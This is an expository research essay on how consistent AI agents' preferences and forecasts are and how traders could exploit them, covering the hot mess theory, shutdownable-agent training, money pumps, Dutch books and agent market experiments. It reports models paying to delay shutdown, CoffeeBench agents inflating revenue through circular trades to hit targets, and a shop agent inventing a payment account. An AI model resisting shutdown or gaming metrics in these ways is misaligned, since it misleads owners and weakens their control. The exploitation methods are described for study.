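Forced choices also leave out the option of refusing. Someone who receives an offer can usually keep what they have, but a model that must choose between A and C starts with neither. It may pick C in a forced choice, yet refuse to pay a cent to swap A for C if it already has A.

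## Checking consistency on longer tasks and under further training

A model can choose between a kayak and a horse in one reply, but an AI purchasing agent may work for hours, collecting quotes, comparing suppliers and placing orders. Even if it ranks outcomes consistently, it could lose track of the job halfway through or handle the same job differently each time.

### The conjecture that smarter agents are less coherent

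If Yudkowsky's argument is right, more capable systems should show fewer inconsistencies that a person could predict. But Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher then at Google, conjectured that agents behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, which he called the hot mess theory. He noted that people, apparently the cleverest animals, often sabotage their own plans. When language models misbehaved, they seldom seemed to be pursuing some other clear goal, and small changes in wording could alter what they did. He also argued that pursuing only one goal severely constrains a system, and that this constraint gets harder to satisfy as the system becomes more complex.

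He tested the idea by asking five colleagues to rank 60 machine learning models, organisms, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and six others to rank them by coherence. Among living creatures, among organisations and among models, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

This is weak evidence, as Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. He suggests that people may find it harder to understand what intelligent creatures are trying to do, so a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look more erratic. His instructions also combined two questions: how well a single fixed goal explains the behaviour, and how far the behaviour undermines itself. Only behaviour that undermines itself wastes resources, but a company with many unrelated goals would do badly on the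 first question even if its departments never got in each other's way.

A less coherent agent may also achieve more if it is more capable overall. Sohl-Dickstein suggests multiplying an agent's total capability by the fraction it applies coherently. By this measure, an agent with capability 100 that applies 80% of it scores 80, while one with capability 300 that applies 40% scores 120. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a reply on LessWrong, calls his arguments too weak for his conclusions and says it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

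### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the conjecture on language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and separated the errors that repeated from those that varied. Bias is the difference between a model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its own average. The two add up to the total error:

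error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A score of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and a score of 1 means its average answer is exactly right and all its error comes from variation between answers. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used KL divergence instead of squared differences to measure distances between probabilities, but the score has the same meaning.

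Suppose two models estimate the price of a machine part that really costs $100. Each gives one of two answers, equally often.

| | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $80 or $84 | $82 | 324 | 4 | 328 | 1% |
| Model B | $99 or $102 | $100.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 90% |

Model B is far more accurate than Model A, and its answers vary less. It still scores as much more incoherent because it has so little bias that variation makes up most of its small error.

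### Longer attempts and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all reasoning models available in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired software that was checked by automatic tests, and answered questions about safety, such as how they would react to being disconnected. In every case, error-incoherence was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, this increase was almost equally steep in models of every size, although the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

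Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. The researchers therefore also split attempts at the same task into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though they were about as accurate.

Allowing more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a more predictable effect, because the variance of an average of E independent answers is the original variance divided by E. If Model B's owner averaged four estimates, the variance would fall from 2.25 to 0.56, and error-incoherence from 90% to 69%. Averaging works for a single question, but it is often impractical in a long task, where each action changes the situation and some actions can't be undone.

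Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Bias and variance both fell with size on these questions, but bias fell faster.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a valley that curved 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. The optimiser moved down it in steps of fixed length from many random starting points, and the networks learned to predict each step from the current position. Each network then had to descend by following its own predictions, so an early mistake changed every later position.

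The larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But every training example showed a correct step towards the right objective. Developers of a real system may reward something slightly different from what they want, and the system could then pursue the wrong objective very consistently. The researchers accept this and worry that such errors would dominate as models become more capable.

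### What the critics dispute

Critics of the study objected that error-incoherence has little to do with whether a system pursues a goal. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by this measure. A very capable system with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score as almost completely incoherent, though it might achieve its aims nearly every time. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this would still be reassuring, because when such a system pursued something it wasn't trained to pursue, its aim would probably change between attempts and during a long task. He added that a system steadily working towards a hidden goal would show up as bias. One critic doubted this, because a deceptive system might behave as intended while it was being measured.

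Another objection was that the best behaviour is sometimes random. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move with probability one third has zero exploitability, but their choices vary as much as possible. If we measured the player's error as the squared distance between each choice and the move that would have won that round, with both written as probabilities, half of the error would be variance.

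Critics also thought the paper overstated the effect of scale, since coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of its comparisons. Sohl-Dickstein answered that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings. However, one of those two is his survey of colleagues' opinions, and the other is the experiment with small networks. The third setting, the only one that compares language models of different sizes, gave mixed results.

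The finding about length is stronger, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it extremely robust. But comparing attempts at the same question may not fully separate the effect of length from the nature of the question. A critic suggested that short arguments can make only a few of the possible answers look plausible, while longer arguments can do so for more of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers even if reasoning for longer did not itself make a model less consistent.

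Another criticism is that the score combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, fail to ask for information it needs, or have everything it needs and still weigh two aims wrongly. An evaluator could separate these cases by repeating the instruction just before the decision, and then by letting the agent ask for more information. Errors that remain after both changes probably come from how the agent weighs its aims. Losing track of earlier information matters most for exploitation, because an agent that forgets what it has given up may buy it back at a loss.

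Hägele and colleagues revised their blog post after these criticisms. They now refer to incoherence "in errors" and describe its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. One member of the team said that the measure concerns whether errors agree across separate attempts, not whether errors within a single attempt are related. A trader usually deals with an agent within a single attempt, so the study does not settle whether agents have the kind of consistency that bears most directly on money pumps.

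### How a trader could use random errors

Random errors alone don't give an agent a preference cycle. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, and values A at $10 more than C, but mistakenly trades A for C in 5% of offers. No series of trades consistent with its preferences will bring it back to A with less money, so it isn't exploitable in the narrow sense.

The agent can still lose money to a patient trader, who keeps offering C for A until the agent makes a mistake, which takes 20 offers on average. The trader then sells A back for almost $10, far more than the three cents from the simplest money pump. The agent is right to accept, because by then buying A leaves it better off. Long tasks give a trader more such opportunities. An agent that makes a mistake once in 1,000 choices has a 63% chance of making at least one in a job that requires 1,000 choices.

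If the errors are independent, the agent's owner can ask the model about each trade three times and take the majority answer, which reduces a 5% error rate to about 0.7%. The same method would not remove a stable cycle. If a model picks C over A 62% of the time because of a real cyclic tendency, the majority of three answers will favour C about 68% of the time. An evaluator can therefore tell the two problems apart by checking whether an inconsistency shrinks or grows when taking the majority answer.

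### What post-training changes

Sohl-Dickstein and his co-authors emphasise that a language model does not start out as an optimiser. Developers have to train it both to pursue an objective and to pursue the right one. Comparing a model before and after this training is therefore a natural way to find out where its consistency comes from.

Post-training generally concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so its choices become less random. It can also create a preference where there was none, as in the coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues. The evidence that post-training creates an overall preference ordering is weaker, because the pretrained GLM-4.5's low score on the ladder test came partly from how the researchers measured its choices.

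Training can make a model more decisive without making it harder to exploit. Suppose a model is offered a loop of three trades that leaves it worse off, and it accepts each trade 62% of the time, independently. It then completes the loop in about 24% of attempts. If further training raises each rate to 90%, the model's choices become more predictable, but it completes the loop about 73% of the time. How exploitable the model is depends on whether training makes the three choices consistent with one another, and ordinary post-training may never compare them.

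### Rewarding the same answer when the wording changes

Developers can also train for consistency directly. They usually record a model's answer to a prompt, add something to the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a remark about what the user believes, and train the model to give its original answer. In 2025, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach to make models less likely to agree with whatever a user thinks or to comply with harmful requests hidden in misleading text. They also tried training the model to keep its internal activity the same, instead of its words.

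This training doesn't require anyone to supply the right answer, because the target is the model's own answer to the plain prompt. It could also reduce position bias by training a model to pick the same item after the two options swap places. A trader could then no longer change the model's choice by reordering the items.

But the training makes a model repeat its first answer, even if that answer was wrong. If Model B learned to always answer $102, its error-incoherence would fall from 90% to zero, but its error would rise from 2.5 to 4.

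The training can also leave a preference cycle in place. A model might choose A over B, B over C and C over A in every wording and every order. It would then be perfectly consistent on each question, and the training would only make the cycle something a trader could exploit more reliably. To remove the cycle, a developer would have to reward the model for giving answers to different questions that are consistent with one another, for example by asking it about all three pairs and lowering the reward when its choices form a cycle. Even this might teach the model to rank items by something irrelevant, such as the length of their descriptions.

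### Training an agent to keep its gaps

Some researchers want to train agents that don't have complete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a way to get an agent that won't resist being shut down. The agent should have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. Thornley proves that such an agent, if it also meets certain other conditions, will never give up anything to make a later shutdown more likely.

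This requires a preferential gap, because an agent that was indifferent between an earlier and a later shutdown would prefer the later one as soon as it offered slightly more. With a gap, the agent can prefer a better long trajectory to a worse one and still have no preference between either of them and a short one.

Ordinary rewards would close such a gap, because an agent that runs longer can usually achieve more. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that keeps it open. They used gridworlds, small maps in which an agent moves from square to square and collects coins. In one, a round ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one.

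The agent plays many rounds in the same gridworld. In round i, a coin of value c earns

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier rounds that had the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most that the agent could have collected in a round of this length.

Dividing by m makes the best short round and the best long round equally rewarding at the start, however valuable their coins are. The first part of the formula then lowers the reward for a length that the agent has chosen too often. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen long rounds ten times in a row. In the eleventh round, N is 10 for a long round and 0 for a short one. The formula therefore multiplies the agent's score by 0.9⁵ = 0.59 if it chooses a long round again, and by 0.9⁻⁵ = 1.69 if it chooses a short one. Over 32 rounds, an agent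 that collects everything it can earns about 16 if it always chooses long rounds, and about 33 on average if it chooses between the two lengths at random with equal probability.

An agent that could count the rounds might alternate between lengths. The researchers prevent this by making every round look the same to the agent, so the best it can do is choose at random. They prove that any policy that maximises the expected total reward chooses each length equally often and collects the most valuable coins for the length it chose.

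Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in nine gridworlds, and the agents learned to do both. They didn't need many more rounds than agents with an ordinary reward to learn to collect coins effectively. But they stored a separate value for each situation, so the experiment couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to new situations.

### From gridworlds to language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested this by training neural-network agents on one set of gridworlds and running them on others. The agents still varied the length of their rounds in the new gridworlds. Depending on the training algorithm, they collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

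The researchers then adapted the reward to text. They gave a language model 2,048 short descriptions of tasks, each with four options: a good and a bad way of doing the task before an early shutdown, and a good and a bad way before a late one. Their later post, also called *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 500 new prompts about other kinds of task, both models chose early and late shutdown almost equally often and hardly ever picked the bad options.

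A second test was further from the training distribution. The model could accept lower scores to make a late shutdown more likely. Suppose early and late shutdowns are equally likely and bring scores of 10 and 100, for an average of 55. The trade reduces these scores to 8 and 90 but raises the probability of a late shutdown to 90%, for an average of 81.8. A model that maximises its expected score will make the trade, but a model with no preference between early and late shutdown has no reason to, because the trade lowers its score whichever happens.

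| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a late shutdown | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying for a later shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

This training included no choices between gambles, so the change in the second and third rows is a real generalisation, but it is incomplete. The trained Qwen still gave paying an average probability of 30%. The researchers also ran control tests to check whether the models had learned the intended rule. Qwen mostly had, since it tended to delay shutdown when this improved its score at each length, and was nearly indifferent when the delay did not lower its score. Llama had learned a cruder rule, and tended not to influence its shutdown even when doing so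 improved its score either way.

These results show that training can produce behaviour that looks like a preferential gap, but indifference would also produce an even split between two options. Thornley and colleagues count any random choice as a lack of preference, whereas the random utility models used to analyse forced choices would treat an even split as a sign that the two options have equal scores. The strongest sign of a gap would be a model that keeps splitting its choices as the long option improves from poor to excellent, but reliably picks the excellent version over the poor one when offered both.

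An agent with a gap in its preferences is safe from a money pump if it remembers what it has turned down, but this training hides the agent's earlier rounds from it. The agent therefore gets no practice in using its memory to avoid losses and would have to learn that elsewhere.

### Whether the gaps would last

A developer might not want to keep such gaps if they make a system less useful. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce a model's performance. The researchers who trained the gaps report only a small loss of usefulness, but they measure usefulness by comparing what the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a round of that length. In one of their gridworlds, a short round offers a coin worth 2 and a long round a coin worth 4. An agent that always chooses long rounds collects 4 each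 time and one that splits its choices evenly averages 3, yet both count as perfectly useful by this measure.

The researchers chose this measure because rewarding the total would teach the agent to prefer long rounds. They expect deployed agents to face gambles over when they will shut down, rather than direct choices between long and short rounds, so an agent need not give up a quarter of its output in practice. But a company that trains its model further may well reward the total. The formula for reward training with a KL penalty shows how quickly this could close a gap. Suppose the model starts with an even split, a long trajectory earns 0.5 more reward than a short one, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. The log-odds of choosing the long trajectory then rise from 0 to 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the trained model chooses it more than 99% of the time.

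So incomplete preferences can survive training that rewards them, but probably won't survive much training that rewards choosing one of the options over the other. A developer who wants to keep them would have to reward them in every later stage of training or in the last one. These gaps in preference might also disappear if an agent builds other agents. In a discussion of their post, one of the researchers accepted that an agent without preferences about shutdown might still create new agents, since nothing in its preferences rules this out. He expected exact copies to keep the gaps. He also thought an agent would find it hard to build a capable successor without them, because it would need its own training process and would have to make sure the successor did what it wanted.

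## Trying to exploit a system with trades, forecasts and markets

A preference cycle found with separate questions doesn't show how much a trader could take from an agent. Suppose an agent has three orderings of three goods: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. It picks one at random with equal probability, much as some language models seem to mix several orderings. Over many questions, its majority choices form a cycle, as in the Condorcet paradox. But its losses to a trader depend on how often it picks a new ordering.

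A trader can run the three-cent loop on this agent, from A to C to B and back to A, by repeating any offer that the agent refuses. If the agent picks a new ordering for every offer, it accepts each offer with probability 2/3. A swap then takes 1.5 offers on average, and a full loop takes 4.5. The agent loses three cents per loop for as long as the trader continues, which is a loss under all three orderings.

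If the agent uses one ordering for the whole session, the trader soon runs out of swaps the agent will accept. An agent that ranks A first refuses to trade. One that ranks C first pays a cent for C and stops. One that ranks B first pays two cents, moving from A to C and then to B, and stops there. The agent makes at most two swaps, and each is an improvement by the ordering it is using.

This protection ends with the session if the goods carry over to the next one. Suppose a purchasing agent starts a new conversation every morning, picks a new ordering, and starts with whatever it bought the day before. The trader then earns one cent a day on average and completes a loop about every three days.

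Forced-choice tests can't distinguish these agents, even if they show that a model's choices fit a mixture of orderings. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) had two recent models choose from menus of Apple Watches, 2,000 times per menu. DeepSeek V4 Flash's choices came closer than GPT-6 Luna's to fitting a mixture of orderings.

### Putting a price on inconsistent purchases

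Economists can estimate possible losses from a record of ordinary purchases. In 2011, Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed the money pump index, the share of a consumer's spending that a trader could have taken by exploiting contradictions among the purchases.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example that we can put in dollars. A consumer buys one basket of goods for $11 when a second basket would have cost $8. Prices then change, and the consumer buys the second basket for $9 when the first would have cost $7. The first purchase suggests that the consumer prefers the first basket, because they paid more for it than the other would have cost. The second purchase suggests the opposite. The consumer paid $3 more than necessary the first time and $2 more the second time, out of total spending of $20, so the index is

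(3 + 2) / (11 + 9) = 25%.

A trader could collect this money by buying each basket when it is cheap and selling it to the consumer when they want it. The first basket costs the trader $7 and sells for $11, and the second costs $8 and sells for $9, for a total profit of $5.

The same calculation works for longer cycles. If xᵢ is the basket in purchase i and pᵢ is the list of prices at the time, the index for a cycle is

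MPI = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁) / Σ pᵢ · xᵢ,

where the basket after the last one is the first. Every basket in the cycle must have cost at least as much as the next one would have cost at the same prices, and at least one must have cost more. Kader's example also has a third purchase, which creates two more cycles with indices of 12.5% and 20%, so the average for this consumer is about 19%. With 25 purchases, there are over a trillion possible cycles of ten purchases alone, so Kader estimates the average from random samples.

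Language models do well on tests of this kind. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) had a GPT model divide budgets between goods and ran each of four kinds of task 100 times. Between 81 and 95 of the runs contained no contradictions, depending on the task. The model also did better than people on the money pump index.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) used a related score, the critical cost efficiency index. A score of 1 means the choices are consistent, and 0.95 means the contradictions would disappear if we counted only baskets costing less than 95% of the budget as affordable. For choices involving risk, average scores ranged from 0.953 for Llama to 1.000 for GPT and DeepSeek, compared with 0.881 to 0.980 for people in similar experiments.

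These tests may have been too easy. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the GPT experiment offered only two goods at a time and fairly few budgets. More goods and more prices would give a model more opportunities to make inconsistent choices.

The money pump index also describes a hypothetical loss. It assumes that the trader knows in advance what the consumer will buy at each set of prices, and that the consumer's tastes didn't change between purchases. A consumer who buys ice cream in July and soup in January may appear inconsistent, but a trader can't exploit this, because the consumer won't buy soup in July. An evaluator has to make an agent offers to find out whether it would keep paying.

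### Running a money pump on a language model

In 2025, Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper constructed money pumps against language models and sets of bets that exploit the models' inconsistent probabilities. Andrews cites this work as evidence that the models' inconsistencies are directly exploitable. How much an agent would lose in practice also depends on its budget, what it remembers, and how long it thinks before it trades, and a live test can vary these one at a time.

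The evaluator first looks for three options whose pairwise choices form a cycle regardless of the order in which each pair is presented. The agent receives one of the three options and some money. Each message offers to swap the agent's current option for another for a small fee, and makes clear that the agent may refuse. An ordinary program keeps the accounts so that the agent can't lose track of what it owns through an arithmetic mistake. If the agent completes the cycle of trades, the evaluator raises the fee and repeats the test until the agent no longer completes it.

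The evaluator should also tell the agent whose money it is spending. As Buchanan and Foster point out, someone who pumps a model takes wealth from the person it acts for. An agent that believes it is playing with toy money has little reason to avoid losses, so its losses would be weak evidence of how it would handle a customer's account.

Small fees create another difficulty. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes agents that traded digital tokens with real money. In tests before launch, the agents often noticed that the market was moving but declined to trade, because their instructions mentioned the 2.3% fee before describing the market. After the developers presented the fee alongside typical daily price movements, the share of observations dominated by fees fell from 32.5% to below 10%. In one version, moving the sentence about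 the fee to the first paragraph made the agents cite fees 74% of the time, although the model, the wording and the market were unchanged.

An agent like this might refuse a money pump just because the offer mentioned the fee first, then accept the same trades from someone who mentioned it last. The evaluator should therefore vary where the offer states the fee and count the agent as safe only if it refuses the loop in every version.

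The evaluator should run the loop both with the earlier trades visible and with them hidden. If the agent loses money only when they are hidden, its owner may be able to prevent the loss by giving it a record of its trades. If it also loses money when they are visible, it has the information it needs but doesn't use it.

The evaluator can then let the agent reflect, either by having it reason before each answer or by stopping after one loop, showing it the accounts and asking whether it wants to continue. More reasoning may well help, since Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the four axioms in language models, but substantially fewer when the models reasoned more.

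*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) had models choose between pairs of resources in a task with a clear objective. The evaluator then pointed out a cycle in a model's choices and asked whether it would like to change its preferences. A model can easily say yes without choosing differently afterwards, so a live test should then offer the model the same trades again.

Running the loop backwards is a useful control because it helps distinguish an agent whose preferences favor one direction from an agent that accepts most offers. Consider an agent that picks a new ordering for every offer and accepts each swap in the usual direction with probability 2/3. If the trader makes each offer only once, the agent completes the loop 30% of the time. In the reverse direction, it accepts each swap with probability 1/3 and completes the loop only 4% of the time. An agent that accepts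 90% of all offers, regardless of what they are, completes the loop 73% of the time in either direction. This second agent loses more money, but correcting the order of its preferences would not help, because it accepts offers without regard to their content.

### Betting against inconsistent forecasts

A trader can also exploit inconsistent beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together lose it money whatever happens. This can happen even if the agent's preferences among goods are consistent, because the inconsistency is in the probabilities it uses to price the bets.

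*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much a trader could earn by correcting a model's probabilities. It treats each probability as a price in a market that rewards traders for moving prices towards the truth. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives log(q/p) dollars if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

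Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. The trader moves both prices to 50%. The trader then loses about 18 cents on the party that wins, from log(0.5/0.6), and gains about 22 cents on the party that loses, from log(0.5/0.4). The trader makes about four cents whoever wins.

Paleka and colleagues built sets of related questions from prediction markets and news articles and asked AI models each question separately. They checked the answers against ten rules. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1, and rewording a question shouldn't change the answer. They counted a failure when a trader betting against the answers could make a guaranteed profit of at least one cent, which is about what probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite would allow. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning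 model from 2024, failed between 18% and 66% of the time, depending on the rule and the source of the questions.

The researchers also tried to repair a forecaster based on GPT-4o mini. Before answering, the repaired version asked the original model several related questions, worked out the prices that a trader would set, and gave the corrected probability. It became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but neither its consistency on other rules nor its accuracy reliably improved. Similarly, after KataGo's developers trained it against one kind of ring attack, it lost to other kinds.

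Checking a list of rules can miss inconsistencies that no rule on the list covers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead calculate the best set of bets that a trader could make against all of a model's answers together. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked is

max over b of [min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1,

where pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, and bᵢ is the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The trader chooses the stakes that give the highest profit in the worst outcome. This profit is zero exactly when the model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

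In one case, a model forecast a share's return for the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 40% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to a return between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to a return between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but their sum is 78.33%, which is 3.34 percentage points too low. At prices set by these probabilities, a trader can buy a bet on each narrow range and sell a bet on the wide one, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it wins. The payouts cancel in every outcome, and the trader keeps a third of the gap, about 1.1 cents.

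Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a share and a date. For each combination, each model answered 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, although the more consistent models tended to be more accurate.

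When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared, so the model could make its answers fit together if it saw all the questions. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. The model did worse on longer-range questions. For a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar.

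Irrelevant remarks also made the forecasts less consistent, in some cases increasing the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The largest increases came when the person asking expressed optimism about the share or offered an uninformed guess of 70%. Even mentioning that their phone battery was at 70% had some effect. Anyone who can choose how to question a model can therefore make it easier to exploit.

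These profits are hypothetical because nobody placed the bets. A model that states a probability hasn't agreed to bet at those odds, and real markets charge fees. Betting against GPT-OSS-120B would guarantee a profit of at least one cent per dollar in only 6 of the 100 cases. A fee of that size would eliminate the guaranteed profit in the other 94, but it would do little to protect Mistral Small 3.2.

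Forecasts can also be inconsistent over time. Suppose a model gives a merger a 50% chance of going through. A court will rule on the merger tomorrow, and the model rates a favorable and an unfavorable ruling as equally likely. Its forecast would rise to 80% after a favorable ruling and fall to 40% after an unfavorable one. These average 60%, so today's forecast is 10 points too low to be consistent with them.

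A trader pays the model 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the merger happens. The trader also bets the model 20 cents at even odds that the ruling will be bad. After a good ruling, the trader sells the ticket back for 80 cents and loses the bet, for a profit of 80 − 50 − 20 = 10 cents. After a bad ruling, the trader sells it back for 40 cents and wins the bet, for a profit of 40 − 50 + 20 = 10 cents. Each trade was fair by the model's probabilities at the time.

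*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the most a trader could take in this way if the agent can't lose more than it has. If D is the distance between the agent's current probabilities and the average of its later ones, the maximum sure loss is D/(1 + D) of its initial wealth. Here D is 0.1, so the model could lose about 9%.

Training on forecasting seems to reduce these inconsistencies even when it doesn't target them. Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained a model with rewards for accurate forecasts and found that a trader could exploit it less on Paleka and colleagues' tests. This makes sense because at least one answer in an inconsistent set must be wrong, and Paleka and colleagues' method finds a correction that improves the total score whatever happens. So inconsistent forecasts lower a model's reward even if no trader appears in training, whereas a preference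 cycle may not.

Other researchers want to train for consistency directly. Andrews proposes using the trader's guaranteed profit as a penalty, which can be calculated without knowing what eventually happened, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) makes limited Dutch books a training objective. The penalty should not replace rewards for accuracy, because a model that is certain every share will rise by 150% tomorrow can be perfectly consistent and still lose all its money.

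### Markets where language models trade with each other

In a market, an agent can lose money even if no one knows its preferences or beliefs in advance. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a type of market that economists have long used to produce price bubbles among people. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 rounds, a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back every share for 14 units.

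A share is worth 14 throughout. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so at that price shares and cash earn the same return. A trader who pays 30 is hoping to sell to someone who will pay more.

The researchers filled markets with 20 copies of the same model. Prices typically differed from 14 by about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 5 with GPT-3.5. In markets of people, the average price was typically off by about 21. In a second set of markets, six different models competed, with four copies of each. The best model finished with an average of 690 units and the worst with 669, a difference of about 3%, so no model gained much at the others' expense.

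Markets of this kind are unusually easy to understand, because anyone can calculate the right price from the instructions. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both propose prices, and traders have to discover the going price from one another's offers. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments with language models in place of people in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. Prices approached their expected level more slowly than with people, or never reached it, and the market distributed the goods less efficiently. Such agents miss beneficial trades but don't suffer a sure loss.

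A system can also trade in a circle on purpose. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has language models run firms in a simulated coffee economy. In one experiment, two copies of GPT-6 Astra ran roasting companies, each with a revenue target of $20,000. Each firm sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Both recorded $30,000 of revenue and ended up with as much coffee as before.

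The payments cancel out, so this isn't a money pump, though it might look like one to someone who looked only at the coffee. The agents chose the trades because revenue was what counted. The owners would be misled if they took that revenue as a sign of a successful business. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other firm, GPT-6 Astra proposed a similar exchange on the first day, but the firms made no trades at inflated prices.

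The arrangement would still expose an agent to exploitation in the wide sense, because each firm had 90 days to pay. A dishonest partner could demand its $30,000 and then refuse to pay what it owed. The agent would have paid $30,000 for coffee worth about $500 because it mistakenly trusted the partner, even though its preferences were consistent and it had understood the deal.

### Shops, persuasion and bargaining

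Claude Sonnet 3.7's trust and helpfulness caused many of its losses in Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people did the physical work.

Employees talked the model into giving them discount codes and some free goods. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks it could have bought for $15.

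All of these losses could have happened without a preference cycle. The model sold the cubes too cheaply because it lacked information it could have looked up. It gave away goods because it was too eager to please. The discounts may have returned because it lost track of its decision to end them, or because it remembered the decision but agreed to discounts again.

In the second phase, the business improved after Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the shop better tools and procedures, including a requirement to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager to control spending. A manager built on a similar model can share the weakness it is supposed to correct, and this one approved lenient treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused.

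Failures that look like poor memory may have another cause. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business, models sometimes forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck on irrelevant problems. These failures had no clear connection with the point at which a run became too long for the model to process all at once, so giving the models more memory would probably not have prevented them.

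In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market from 2025, some language models acted as agents for customers and others for businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying fast gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. A business could exploit this without deceiving anyone, by answering sooner. Telling the customers' agents to wait for several proposals would remove that advantage, unless they then favoured whichever proposal came first on the list.

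Bargaining needs a different standard of loss. Suppose a buyer values a machine at $100 and the seller would accept $60. Both gain at any price in between. If the seller's agent negotiates a price of $98, it has taken $38 of the $40 in possible gains, and we might say it exploited the buyer's agent in the wide sense. But the buyer is still $2 better off than without a deal, so this is not a money pump. To measure how much a weak negotiator costs its owner, the evaluator can put a stronger one in the same position and compare the prices.

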